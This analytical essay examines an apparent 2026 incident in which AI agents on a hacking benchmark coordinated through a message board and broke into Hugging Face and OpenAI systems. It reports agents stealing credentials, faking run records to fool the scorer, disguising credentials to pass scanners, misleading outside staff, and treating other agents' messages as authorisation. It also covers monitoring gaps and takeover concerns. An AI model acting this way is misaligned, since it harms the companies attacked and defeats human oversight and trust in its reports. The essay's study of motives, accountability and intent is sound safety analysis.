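The split between the two leading motives is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues write that the two were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents in the smaller group may have wanted transcripts for some purpose other than finding a solution. Removing those agents from the group would widen the gap. Errors in the other direction would narrow it, and the groups would be equal if 15 of the 60 or so "scorer" agents were actually solution seekers. The investigators could not check the labels in detail, so nobody knows how many are wrong or which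 group the errors inflate.

Many of the agents may not have had a definite primary motive. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and joined in the broad hope of finding something interesting to share. For example, JAN183411, which later became the first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, thought of retrieving hidden logs from earlier attempts at its exact task. It added that "even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration", and that it had a large budget and could help the "broader ecosystem". An analysis agent could reasonably tag this passage for solutions, exploration and helping peers.

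The 100 agents joined at eight o'clock, about four hours after 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server return private files. By then, another agent had reproduced the method and posted it, and a third, MARB051, had put out an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. The new arrivals found a working attack and other agents' reasons for joining it, so their motives may differ from those of the agents that began looking for a way in before there was an attack to join.

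The board's founder had started that search on the morning of 9 July, when it asked for a login to the restricted CyberGym dataset. The runs in the dataset might have shown how another model had attacked the same software, but it is less clear what they could have revealed about ExploitGym's scorer. So in this first search the founder seems to have been looking for solutions at least as much as for information about grading. Soon afterwards, though, it told PHASEONE[big] that the flags were known but the scorer was strict, so it did have the scorer in mind that morning. Its published reasoning about the dataset doesn't make clear which it wanted.

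By the time JAN183411 was considering what to look for, another agent had "already searched GLM5 and found zero". GLM-5 was the model whose runs were in the dataset, so the data that prompted the first search had apparently proved useless, but the attack continued.

I would still expect the scorer to have been the most common main reason among the agents that joined on 11 July.

For more than a day, agents on the board had mainly been trying to fool the scorer, and MARB051 stopped working on a project that directly targeted it in order to organise the attack. This evidence comes from what the agents were doing before the attack, so it doesn't depend on how those 100 transcripts were tagged.

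### Helping other agents and following orders

Several agents gave up their own chances of success for the sake of the group, which is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. One of them, KAM1196A, reasoned its way towards keeping a promise that would almost certainly make it fail.

Many of these sacrifices were experiments on the scorer. Agents couldn't watch the scorer because it ran only after they had submitted their answers and shut down. Agent 49903 suggested leaving behind a program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. Several agents tried this, although a fault in the program could make them fail their task and they would never see the result. On 11 July, agent URI23816B managed to send back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, with technical help from about half a dozen others.

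Other agents pressured volunteers. EARLY[big] still had a very large budget when recruiters asked it to end its run for an experiment of this kind. It worried that "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance" (an "oracle" is a source of information about the scorer). The others told it to go ahead, and it agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Wijk and colleagues could not establish how the experiment ended. In an earlier case, agent 53927 volunteered to try to force a reset of its virtual computer. Its transcript stops right after the attempt, and the other agents posted warnings not to repeat it.

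These cases are less selfless than they first look. EARLY[big] was poisoned and thought it would probably fail anyway. Recruiters often looked for agents with little budget left, which also had little to lose. 49903, whose idea it was, removed its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high for the small benefit. The experiments show that agents gave some weight to the success of others, but not that they would sacrifice a good chance of passing.

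The ordinary help agents gave each other may be better evidence. In most cases, agents shared information and exploits with no clear benefit to their own task. Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents free-riding on the work of others, and explicit trades made up very little of the traffic. One agent reasoned that a tool it was making would help the board but not itself, and made it anyway.

Only 21 of the 100 recruits got the tag for helping peers, which is odd because Wijk and colleagues write elsewhere in their report that agents joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. The most likely explanation is that the tag covered only agents that stated this motive explicitly. Agents were already working together to learn about the scorer, so an agent could write that it wanted the scorer's source code and mean that the group needed it.

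The analysis agents tagged 25 of the 100 as acting on an assignment or a division of labour, which is different from helping. OpenAI describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on, treating the message as permission although the other agent had no authority to give it.

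The board could also stop agents from acting. One agent found that it could send email from the hijacked sandbox on Modal, and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent. Agent 38148c, which had found the credentials, vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they treated messages on the board as instructions. Investigating this was outside the scope of Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI confirms that it trains its models to work together through an official tool, which lets a model hand parts of a task to a few helpers. On the board, however, agents with unrelated tasks gave one another orders,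 and some refused them, including one that wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was "clearly unethical. We won't."

### Access that might be useful later

Agents also collected things they had no immediate use for. The analysis agents tagged 66 of the 100 recruits as having a general interest in infrastructure or credentials. During the attack, agents took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and messaging platform. OpenAI writes in its summary post that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing whatever might help the collective. One of them noted the change: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

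Cotra's warning about AI takeover rests partly on this kind of behaviour. In her post about the investigation, quoted in *Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026), she writes that agents were often interested in "generically improving the capabilities of the 'swarm'" even when this didn't help with their task. She says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", on a path that starts with agents taking over the AI company itself.

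Cotra compares the incident with the reward hacks that were publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file it was not supposed to see. By July, over a thousand agents were working together for days to undermine the scoring process. She fears that a similar jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could produce agents that try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that it could draw in later, more capable models. She agrees that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer, and she does not claim that the agents in the incident were trying to take over anything.

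Cotra's 50% is an impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The main question for her argument is whether the remaining distance is more of the same. Larger groups and longer projects would be more of the same, but resisting human control might require a different motive from fooling an automated scorer, and the July transcripts contain little sign of one. Cotra could reply that the skills would carry over, and that agents that care enough about their score may come to see human control as another obstacle to it.

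When agents said why they wanted access, the reason was usually related to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that tampered with the package server's store of software was trying to get control of the target in its own task. PHASEONE[big] seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no link to the ExploitGym targets, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget. Another agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either, partly because that wasn't part of its task, but it kept attacking.

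There is the least evidence about why the agents acted in the incidents where they gained the most power. On 13 July they obtained administrator credentials for OpenAI's package server, and Wijk and colleagues are not sure whether or how the agents used them. On 19 July agents gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster. A different internal model was responsible for part of that, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover it. OpenAI describes the steps in detail but gives almost none of the agents' reasoning for them. Transcripts of that reasoning would be the most useful evidence for determining whether agents had begun to value access for its own sake.

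### Whom the agents were hiding from

The reports agree that the agents tried to conceal what they were doing, but differ somewhat on whom the agents wanted to deceive. The answer affects how alarming the concealment is.

The automated scorer was the main target. One agent planned a "sanitized fake trajectory", a false record of its run that would show only an honest-looking exploit, and hoped the scorer would read it instead of the real one. OpenAI found many such attempts, as did Wijk and colleagues, and both describe the agents as very open about them in their reasoning.

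Agents also tried to get past automated security checks. Wijk and colleagues report that agents often reasoned about how to do this, for both Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's. In one example, a scanner blocked an upload because it contained a stolen credential, and the agent planned to disguise the credential. In the examples the researchers saw, agents were short-sighted and dealt with a check because it blocked their next step. The researchers saw no elaborate attempts to cover tracks, but they are not confident that their search would have caught them.

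OpenAI's technical report mentions "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers, only the automated task graders". This leaves out the security checks and the people at Hugging Face, who were the targets in the clearest cases that Wijk and colleagues found. Besides the pull request with the misleading description, an agent gave a malicious configuration file an innocent label. Another, requesting access to a dataset, chose one stolen account over others because it looked better established and so more likely to win approval. These agents were misleading outsiders to get something from them. If "human reviewers" means OpenAI's own staff, the company's sentence may well be correct.

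The agents' carelessness about their written reasoning supports this. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but wrote out their plans to do so a few lines away, where anyone reading the transcript would see them. An agent worried about human readers would have had good reason to be more careful, unless it assumed that nobody would look. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents thought a scorer would ignore their reasoning. They suggest that the belief may come from training, since OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write there.

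The falsified results could have misled people too. So the finding that agents rarely meant to deceive humans is reassuring about their motives in July, but it gives little reason to trust the records.

### OpenAI's explanation from training

None of this explains why the agents cared so much about passing a test, or why so many of them were willing to break rules to do it. OpenAI tries to explain both in its technical report, in a section on lessons for alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend). It blames a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal.

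The explanation begins with reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score, including cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a weakness that let it reach the hidden original, copied the software, and received the reward. According to OpenAI's summary post, the agent briefly wondered whether this was allowed, then reasoned, "We just need solve. Fine."

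Training rewarded another agent for getting around a broken task. The agent had to publish a post on a practice website so that it showed a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that it could give itself full control of the computer, and changed the time that way. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from training and found that both cheating and this kind of probing had become more common in runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

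Persistence is also part of the explanation. The agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to end up on the message board. Task difficulty mattered too. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

Finally, OpenAI thinks the agents' habit of leaving one another messages grew out of training with its official collaboration tool. Working with other agents helped when the tool was available, and in rare cases models began to improvise channels when it was not. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat in the training run OpenAI examined, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The model had also trained while the first message board was in use, so it was probably already familiar with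 using the package server for messages by July.

This explanation is plausible, and the figure for unsolved tasks is strong evidence that being stuck led agents to the board. The evidence for the rest is weaker. Rising rates of probing during training show that the tendency existed before the attack, but they can't show how much it contributed, and OpenAI's summary post says only that it "may have" done so. The link with reasoning effort could also arise simply because an agent that runs for longer has more time to come across the board, however persistent it is.

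Reward hacking also doesn't show which of the two leading accounts of what the agents wanted is right, because stealing an exploit and fooling the scorer are both unintended ways to get a high score. It explains the sacrifices least well, since an agent that wrecks its own run gets no reward for another agent's success. To account for them, OpenAI's summary post adds another cause, that agents adopted goals from one another. This describes what happened on the board but doesn't explain why models that had learned to chase their own scores were so ready to adopt other agents' goals.

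### Which explanations conflict

Several of these accounts can be true of one agent at once. Suppose an agent downloads a private dataset because a coordinator told it to. The coordinator is looking for clues about the scorer to help stuck agents pass, and training has made the model inclined to look for workarounds like this. Obedience, curiosity about the scorer, helpfulness and reward hacking would all be correct answers, because each describes a different step in the explanation.

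OpenAI's July statement conflicts with the METR and Redwood findings if "solutions" means flags, since most of the agents on the board already had theirs. If it means working exploits, the two accounts differ only over how many agents wanted exploits and how many wanted to understand the scorer. If the 60 to 30 split held for all 700 attackers, which nobody has checked, about 420 would have been mainly interested in the scorer and about 210 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and those 210 would still have been enough to mount a serious attack.

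Helping the group conflicts with pursuing one's own score only when an agent has to choose between them. The sacrifices are the best examples, but in most of those the agent already thought its own chances were poor. Similarly, an agent's reasons for wanting access, whether for its own sake or for the test, conflict only once the access is no longer useful for the test. An agent that kept extending its control after passing its task or giving up on it would be much better evidence for the more alarming view, that agents wanted access for its own sake, than one that took every credential it could find while still looking for a way to pass.

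## The view that company decisions explain the incident

Some critics think OpenAI's own decisions explain the attack on Hugging Face. They say investigators should not start by asking what the agents wanted, because talk of motives makes those decisions harder to see. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, where they write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans".

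### The argument and its premises

Put as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. What an agent does depends on its training, instructions, permissions and environment.
2. People at the company chose all of these.
3. The company's decisions therefore explain what the agents did, and the company should answer for it.
4. Words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" draw attention to the agents instead, and may help the company defend itself.

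OpenAI's experiments support the first premise. After the attack, the company built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, instead of the lighter instructions the company uses in research. Differently trained models also misbehaved in the same environment. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and on 19 July another internal model with different late-stage training regained administrator rights over OpenAI's package server.

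The second premise is too strong. OpenAI did not intend to reward cheating in training, and some of the weaknesses the agents used were previously unknown flaws in another company's software. But a company can be at fault for a risk it didn't choose if it should have checked for it. The argument still works with a weaker premise, that people chose these things or could have checked them.

The critics object to the word "rogue" for different reasons. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, takes it to mean that an agent independently decided to do something prohibited, and argues that OpenAI had not restricted its agents. He was writing mainly about later incidents, in which agents collecting routine data resorted to hacking, including on government websites. His argument does not apply well to the Hugging Face incident, because network controls were supposed to keep those agents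 off the internet, and some of them wrote that the attack went beyond what the user had authorised.

Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines. But he also discusses the agents' goal in attacking Hugging Face and calls it interesting, so he objects to the word, not to asking what agents are after. Even Higgins makes a quite useful claim about what agents pursue when he predicts that unrestricted agents "will attempt to complete data research tasks using whatever means are available".

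Nguyen and colleagues have a legal reason for focusing on company decisions. They fear that if investigators start by asking why a model behaved as it did, the company can present the incident as new and unforeseeable. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards that a company can be held accountable for.

Their worry has some basis. In US negligence law, a company is generally liable only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, and OpenAI has blamed the attack on a rare combination of circumstances. When a Senate inquiry began in September, an OpenAI spokesperson told Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, that the incident was a warning about "increasingly capable AI across the industry". The spokesperson also said OpenAI was strengthening its security, but the statement makes the problem sound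 common to the whole technology.

### What OpenAI decided before the attack

Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first warning inside OpenAI and the shutdown of the last copy of the model. These are the main steps up to the restart, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI did | What agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| By May | Gave many research runs the same login for the package server | Used the login to build the first message board, and on 26 June to help them gain administrator rights |
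| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw forbidden internet access | By 4 June, could reach outside addresses of their choice through the server |
| 27 June | Traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop | By 29 June, were running their own code on the server |
| 5–6 July | Rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login and blocked the weaknesses they had found | Failed in three early attempts to reach outside addresses |
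| 7 July | Restarted the hacking tests | Reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July |

OpenAI also ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. This is probably the easiest decision to defend, because a test can only measure what a model can do if the model tries, but it made isolating the test more important. The impossible tasks are harder to judge, because OpenAI does not make clear how much it knew about them before July.

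The decision of 27 June looks worst because the responders already knew about the message board. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. If both statements are true, what the responders learned in June did not reach those leaders. That is an organisational failure, and understanding it requires no theory of the agents. OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call advice.

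The company also had a tool that might have helped, which used models to check agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It had mostly applied this tool to its internal coding agents, not to research runs. OpenAI estimates that the tool's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

Nguyen and colleagues make an important mistake in their entry for 27 June, which has roughly 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. Those are the METR and Redwood figures for the rebuilt server between 8 and 13 July, so they don't show what the responders could have seen in June. The 64 days run to 29 July, when OpenAI shut down a little-used copy of the model, but it had stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July, 55 days after the first warning.

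Their case doesn't depend on either figure, because stopping the tests for good on 27 June would have prevented the July attack, whatever the agents' goals were.

### What an account of the agents' aims adds

But OpenAI did act before the attack. On 5 and 6 July, its staff treated the problem as a compromised server and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Within about a day of the restart, agents had found another way onto the internet.

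The repairs had closed some routes without changing what the agents were pursuing. The agents still had tasks they could not solve, and their training still made them persistent. Someone who understood this on 6 July would have expected them to look for another way out, and might have kept the tests paused or at least removed the tasks that no model had ever solved.

This prediction is easy to make in hindsight, and a cautious security engineer could have made it without knowing anything about AI training. But the engineer would have relied on a simple account of motive, treating the agents as attackers who wanted something and would try again.

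Such an account does not require believing that an agent has a mind. A chess player expects a computer opponent to protect its queen without supposing that the computer cares about the queen. Similarly, "the agent was pursuing a pass" can mean only that it kept choosing actions that seemed likely to lead to a pass, and changed its approach when an action failed. It implies nothing about experience or blame. Even if Nguyen and colleagues are right that models have no independent intent, investigators would still need to know which results the agents tended to seek.

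They also claim there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. This is true if control means being able to switch the agents off, which OpenAI eventually did. But if it means keeping the agents confined while they worked, the failure of the July repairs is evidence that OpenAI could not do this with the controls it had.

Some decisions require investigators to know more about motive than others. On 6 July, it would have been enough to know that stuck agents looked for ways around their tasks. The dispute over solutions and the scorer matters more for designing later tests, because the two motives call for different precautions.

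### Competition over attention, remedies and blame

The two explanations are compatible, since the model's persistence and the decision to restart the tests both contributed to the attack. The disagreement is over how people use the explanations.

Investigators have limited time and access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI let METR and Redwood study the agents' behaviour, but that their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The main outside study based on OpenAI's internal records is therefore about the agents. This is better evidence than the popularity of the word "rogue" that attention has gone to the agents when it should have gone to the company.

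The explanations also suggest different remedies. OpenAI should change its training if the main problem is the model's tendencies, but it should change who hears about an alert and who can stop a run if the main problem is the company's decisions. On remedies, OpenAI is closer to its critics than its language suggests. Its plan of action covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and only the alignment part is mainly about the models' tendencies. Under one new rule, when monitoring of written reasoning sets off an urgent alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert of 27 June came from a different kind of monitor, but a similar rule would have required the responders to stop the run, because they had confirmed that something was wrong.

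The choice of explanation matters most for liability, though evidence about the agents will not always help the company. If their behaviour was a surprise, OpenAI can argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. But the rise in cheating and probing during training was visible in records OpenAI already had, and a lawyer could argue that the company should have checked them earlier. Similarly, in many US states, an owner who knew that a dog was dangerous is more likely to be liable for a bite, so the dog's temperament is relevant to the owner's liability.

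Criminal law fits the case less well. In a letter to OpenAI released in September, Senator Blumenthal wrote that breaking into other firms could count as a federal crime (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The main US hacking statute applies to people who intentionally access computers without authorisation. Prosecutors can't charge an agent, and nothing OpenAI or the outside investigators have published suggests that any employee meant to break into Hugging Face. Negligence and consumer protection claims usually avoid this difficulty because they concern what the company did, what it told people and how much care it took.

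### What the official inquiries ask

Most of the official questions so far are about the company, including many from people who talk about rogue agents. Blumenthal uses the word "rogue" eight times in his letter, but none of his seven numbered questions is about what the agents wanted. In two of them he asks for lists of what agents did or where they communicated, and in one of those he also asks how OpenAI failed to notice. The other five are about the company's conduct, such as whether it restricted the outside investigators and when its safety committee learned of the breaches.

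Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry the same week. He asked OpenAI's chief executive, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Kapko reports that he also demanded internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley sent 16 questions and called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew what the agents were doing.

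These letters count against the fourth premise, because both senators asked about management despite the talk of rogue agents. Such talk might still influence a court deciding whether the attack was foreseeable, and Nguyen and colleagues are mainly worried about enforcement.

In House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee ask both how the models got around safeguards and why nobody noticed sooner. Representative Casar's office asked about possible negligence in a letter. Casar later called OpenAI's reply of 31 August insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had requested. Those logs could help with either explanation, since they might show what the agents were doing and what a responder could have seen.

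State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, have focused on the company. In August a coalition of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Such people could be important witnesses.

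Alabama followed with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records. In the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), Steve Marshall warns of "rogue AI", but the legal question is whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws by failing to ensure its products were safe. California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of its models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Nguyen and colleagues also list Montana and Florida. Florida was already suing OpenAI before the attack, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks.

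The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has the broadest inquiry. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and planned to seek information from METR too, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October.

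As of early December 2026, the latest reported step in any of these inquiries was a subpoena from Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported the subpoena on 2 November. There were no reports that any inquiry had reached a finding about the attack.

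## Why one record can support several motives

An agent's actions depend on its goals, beliefs and abilities together, and a record of those actions shows only the combined result. An investigator can make almost any goal fit the record by changing the beliefs they attribute to the agent. Better records would only partly solve this problem.

Suppose an activity log shows that an agent had the correct flag and didn't submit it. The agent may not have cared about passing, or it may have been unwilling to cheat. It may also have badly wanted to pass but misunderstood the scorer, which is what Wijk and colleagues found with agents on the message board. Misunderstanding the scorer can therefore lead to the same behavior as not wanting to pass.

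*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, in which knowing two helps an observer infer the third. People can safely assume that a dog wants food, so where it looks shows where it thinks the food is. With a language model, observers are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, which makes any account of them "very underdetermined".

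### Many goals can fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem called inverse reinforcement learning. They observe an agent's behaviour and try to infer its reward function, which gives each situation a score and stands for the agent's goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, producing behaviour from a given reward function.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given pattern of behaviour. They assumed that the agent acts optimally, so that no other behaviour would earn it more. Let R(s) be the reward for being in situation s, π(s) the action the agent takes there, and P(s′ | s, a) the chance that action a leads from s to s′. V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from s onwards if it carries on as observed, with later rewards counting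 for less. The behaviour is optimal for R exactly when, for every situation s and every action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sums run over all the situations s′ that could come next. In words, no other action leads, on average, to a better position than the one the agent chose.

Many reward functions meet this condition. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that one of them is a reward of zero everywhere. It makes both sides of the inequality zero, so any behaviour is compatible with an agent that has no goals. Because V is a weighted sum of rewards, any positive mixture of two reward functions that meet the condition also meets it. Suppose a private dataset contains both old solutions and clues about the scorer. Downloading it is optimal whether the agent wants only the solutions, only the clues, or both in any proportion. Watching the agent download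 more datasets like it would not reveal the proportion.

Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is sensible for an engineer who wants a robot to copy a skill, but an investigator who used it would be choosing a motive by convention.

Real agents also make mistakes, which makes the problem worse. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is about inferring what humans want, but its argument applies to any agent that may be irrational. It describes an agent by a reward function R, which represents the agent's goal, and a planner p, which turns that goal into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes the agent's biases, poor foresight and false beliefs. Even if an observer knows π perfectly and can predict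 every action, any reward function R still fits π when paired with some planner, because one possible planner produces π whatever the goal is.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

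| Planner and reward | The agent they describe |
|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever it wanted |
| (p_g, R_π) | Wants only to take the action it takes at each moment, and never looks ahead |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Wants to avoid every action it takes, and always picks the worst option |

p_π is the planner that always produces π, and p_g is the planner that always picks the action with the largest immediate reward. R_π gives a reward of 1 for the action the agent actually takes and 0 for any other.

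An investigator can also reverse both the goal and the planning in the explanation that seems right. An agent that wants to pass and plans well becomes one that wants to fail and plans as badly as possible. The two agents behave identically, and the reversal adds almost nothing to the length of the program that describes the agent, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

The argument has limits. Simplicity depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. Nobody investigating the Hugging Face attack would suggest that the agents wanted to fail, but investigators rule this out by assuming that the agents were fairly competent, and that assumption doesn't come from the logs.

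### Observations and assumptions that narrow the answer

Observing an agent in varied environments helps a great deal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an observer who can choose the environments in which an agent acts. If the observer can arrange any environment with the same situations and actions, a small number of experiments recovers the reward function as fully as theory allows. Some ambiguity always remains, because doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. In the dataset example, the observer would offer the agent one dataset with only solutions and another with only clues, and see which it took.

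*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents whose choices are partly random in a particular way. It shows that an observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different levels of patience (how much it discounts later rewards).

These results assume that the observer already understands how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that watching the agent in more environments may not show whether this assumption is true. They think people can infer one another's motives because people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. There is less reason to trust such assumptions when the agent is a language model. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness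 in Language Model Agents* (2026), the assumptions behind existing methods are unlikely to hold for such agents.

Another approach is to measure beliefs separately from goals. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tries this with a language model that moves around a simple grid world described in text, where the researchers know the best action. They estimate the model's beliefs from its own reports and its activations (the numbers it computes internally), then infer its preferences from its actions. But finding information in the activations shows only that it is available to the model, which may not use it when acting.

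Wijk and colleagues worked from transcripts and messages, so for the agents' beliefs they relied mostly on what the agents wrote.

### What it means to intend an outcome

An action has many effects, and an investigator usually wants to know which of them the agent intended. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) proposes roughly that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition. It counts an outcome as intended if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome.

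Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car is a side effect he foresaw but did not intend.

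In the same way, an agent attacking Hugging Face could foresee that the company's staff would have to clean up afterwards. The agent would have had just as much reason to attack if the staff had already faced the same work for some other reason, so the clean-up was a side effect. Under this definition an agent also intends the steps it needs to reach its goal, so an agent that broke in only to learn about the scorer still intended to break in.

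Some legal concepts of intent include side effects that are almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. Ward and colleagues deliberately leave this "indirect intent" out of their definition.

The simple definition fails when an agent has two sufficient reasons. Suppose an agent wants both solutions and clues about the scorer, and either would be enough to make it attack. Guarantee it the solutions and it still attacks for the clues, and the reverse is also true. The simple definition would wrongly imply that it intended to get neither. The formal definitions deal with this by holding a set of outcomes fixed together. Leaving out some detail about chance, the condition given by Ward and colleagues is

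E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it],

where E[U | π] is the value the agent expects from its actual behaviour π, π̂ is an alternative, and Y is a set of outcomes. If the agent could have had everything in Y anyway, the alternative would have been at least as good. Y must also contain nothing superfluous, which keeps side effects out.

The motive investigators infer from an action depends on which alternative they compare it with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He could have taken another job that paid the same and pleased his parents, or not worked at all. He intended both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job, since he would have had the money either way.

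This could explain some disagreements about agents such as MARB051, which dropped its work on the scorer to organise the attack. It probably attacked rather than give up on its task because it intended to get a pass. It attacked rather than continue working on the scorer because it intended to get something Hugging Face offered that the scorer work didn't, such as private data. Two investigators could each give one of these explanations while agreeing on everything the agent did and thought.

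The definition also depends on the agent's beliefs. In an old philosophical example that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

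Ward and colleagues try to avoid this dependence with a behavioural test, in which the observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the test matches their definition for an agent that responds optimally to every such change and never changes course without a gain. Real models may not behave like this. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making an explosive when asked, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

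Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have had the belief that the instructions were for making an explosive until the user named it. Or it may have had that belief from the start, and the new wording changed the balance between its goals of being helpful and avoiding harm. So even when investigators change the situation in a controlled way, they may not be able to tell whether a belief or a goal explains the change in behavior.

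### The intentional stance and its limits

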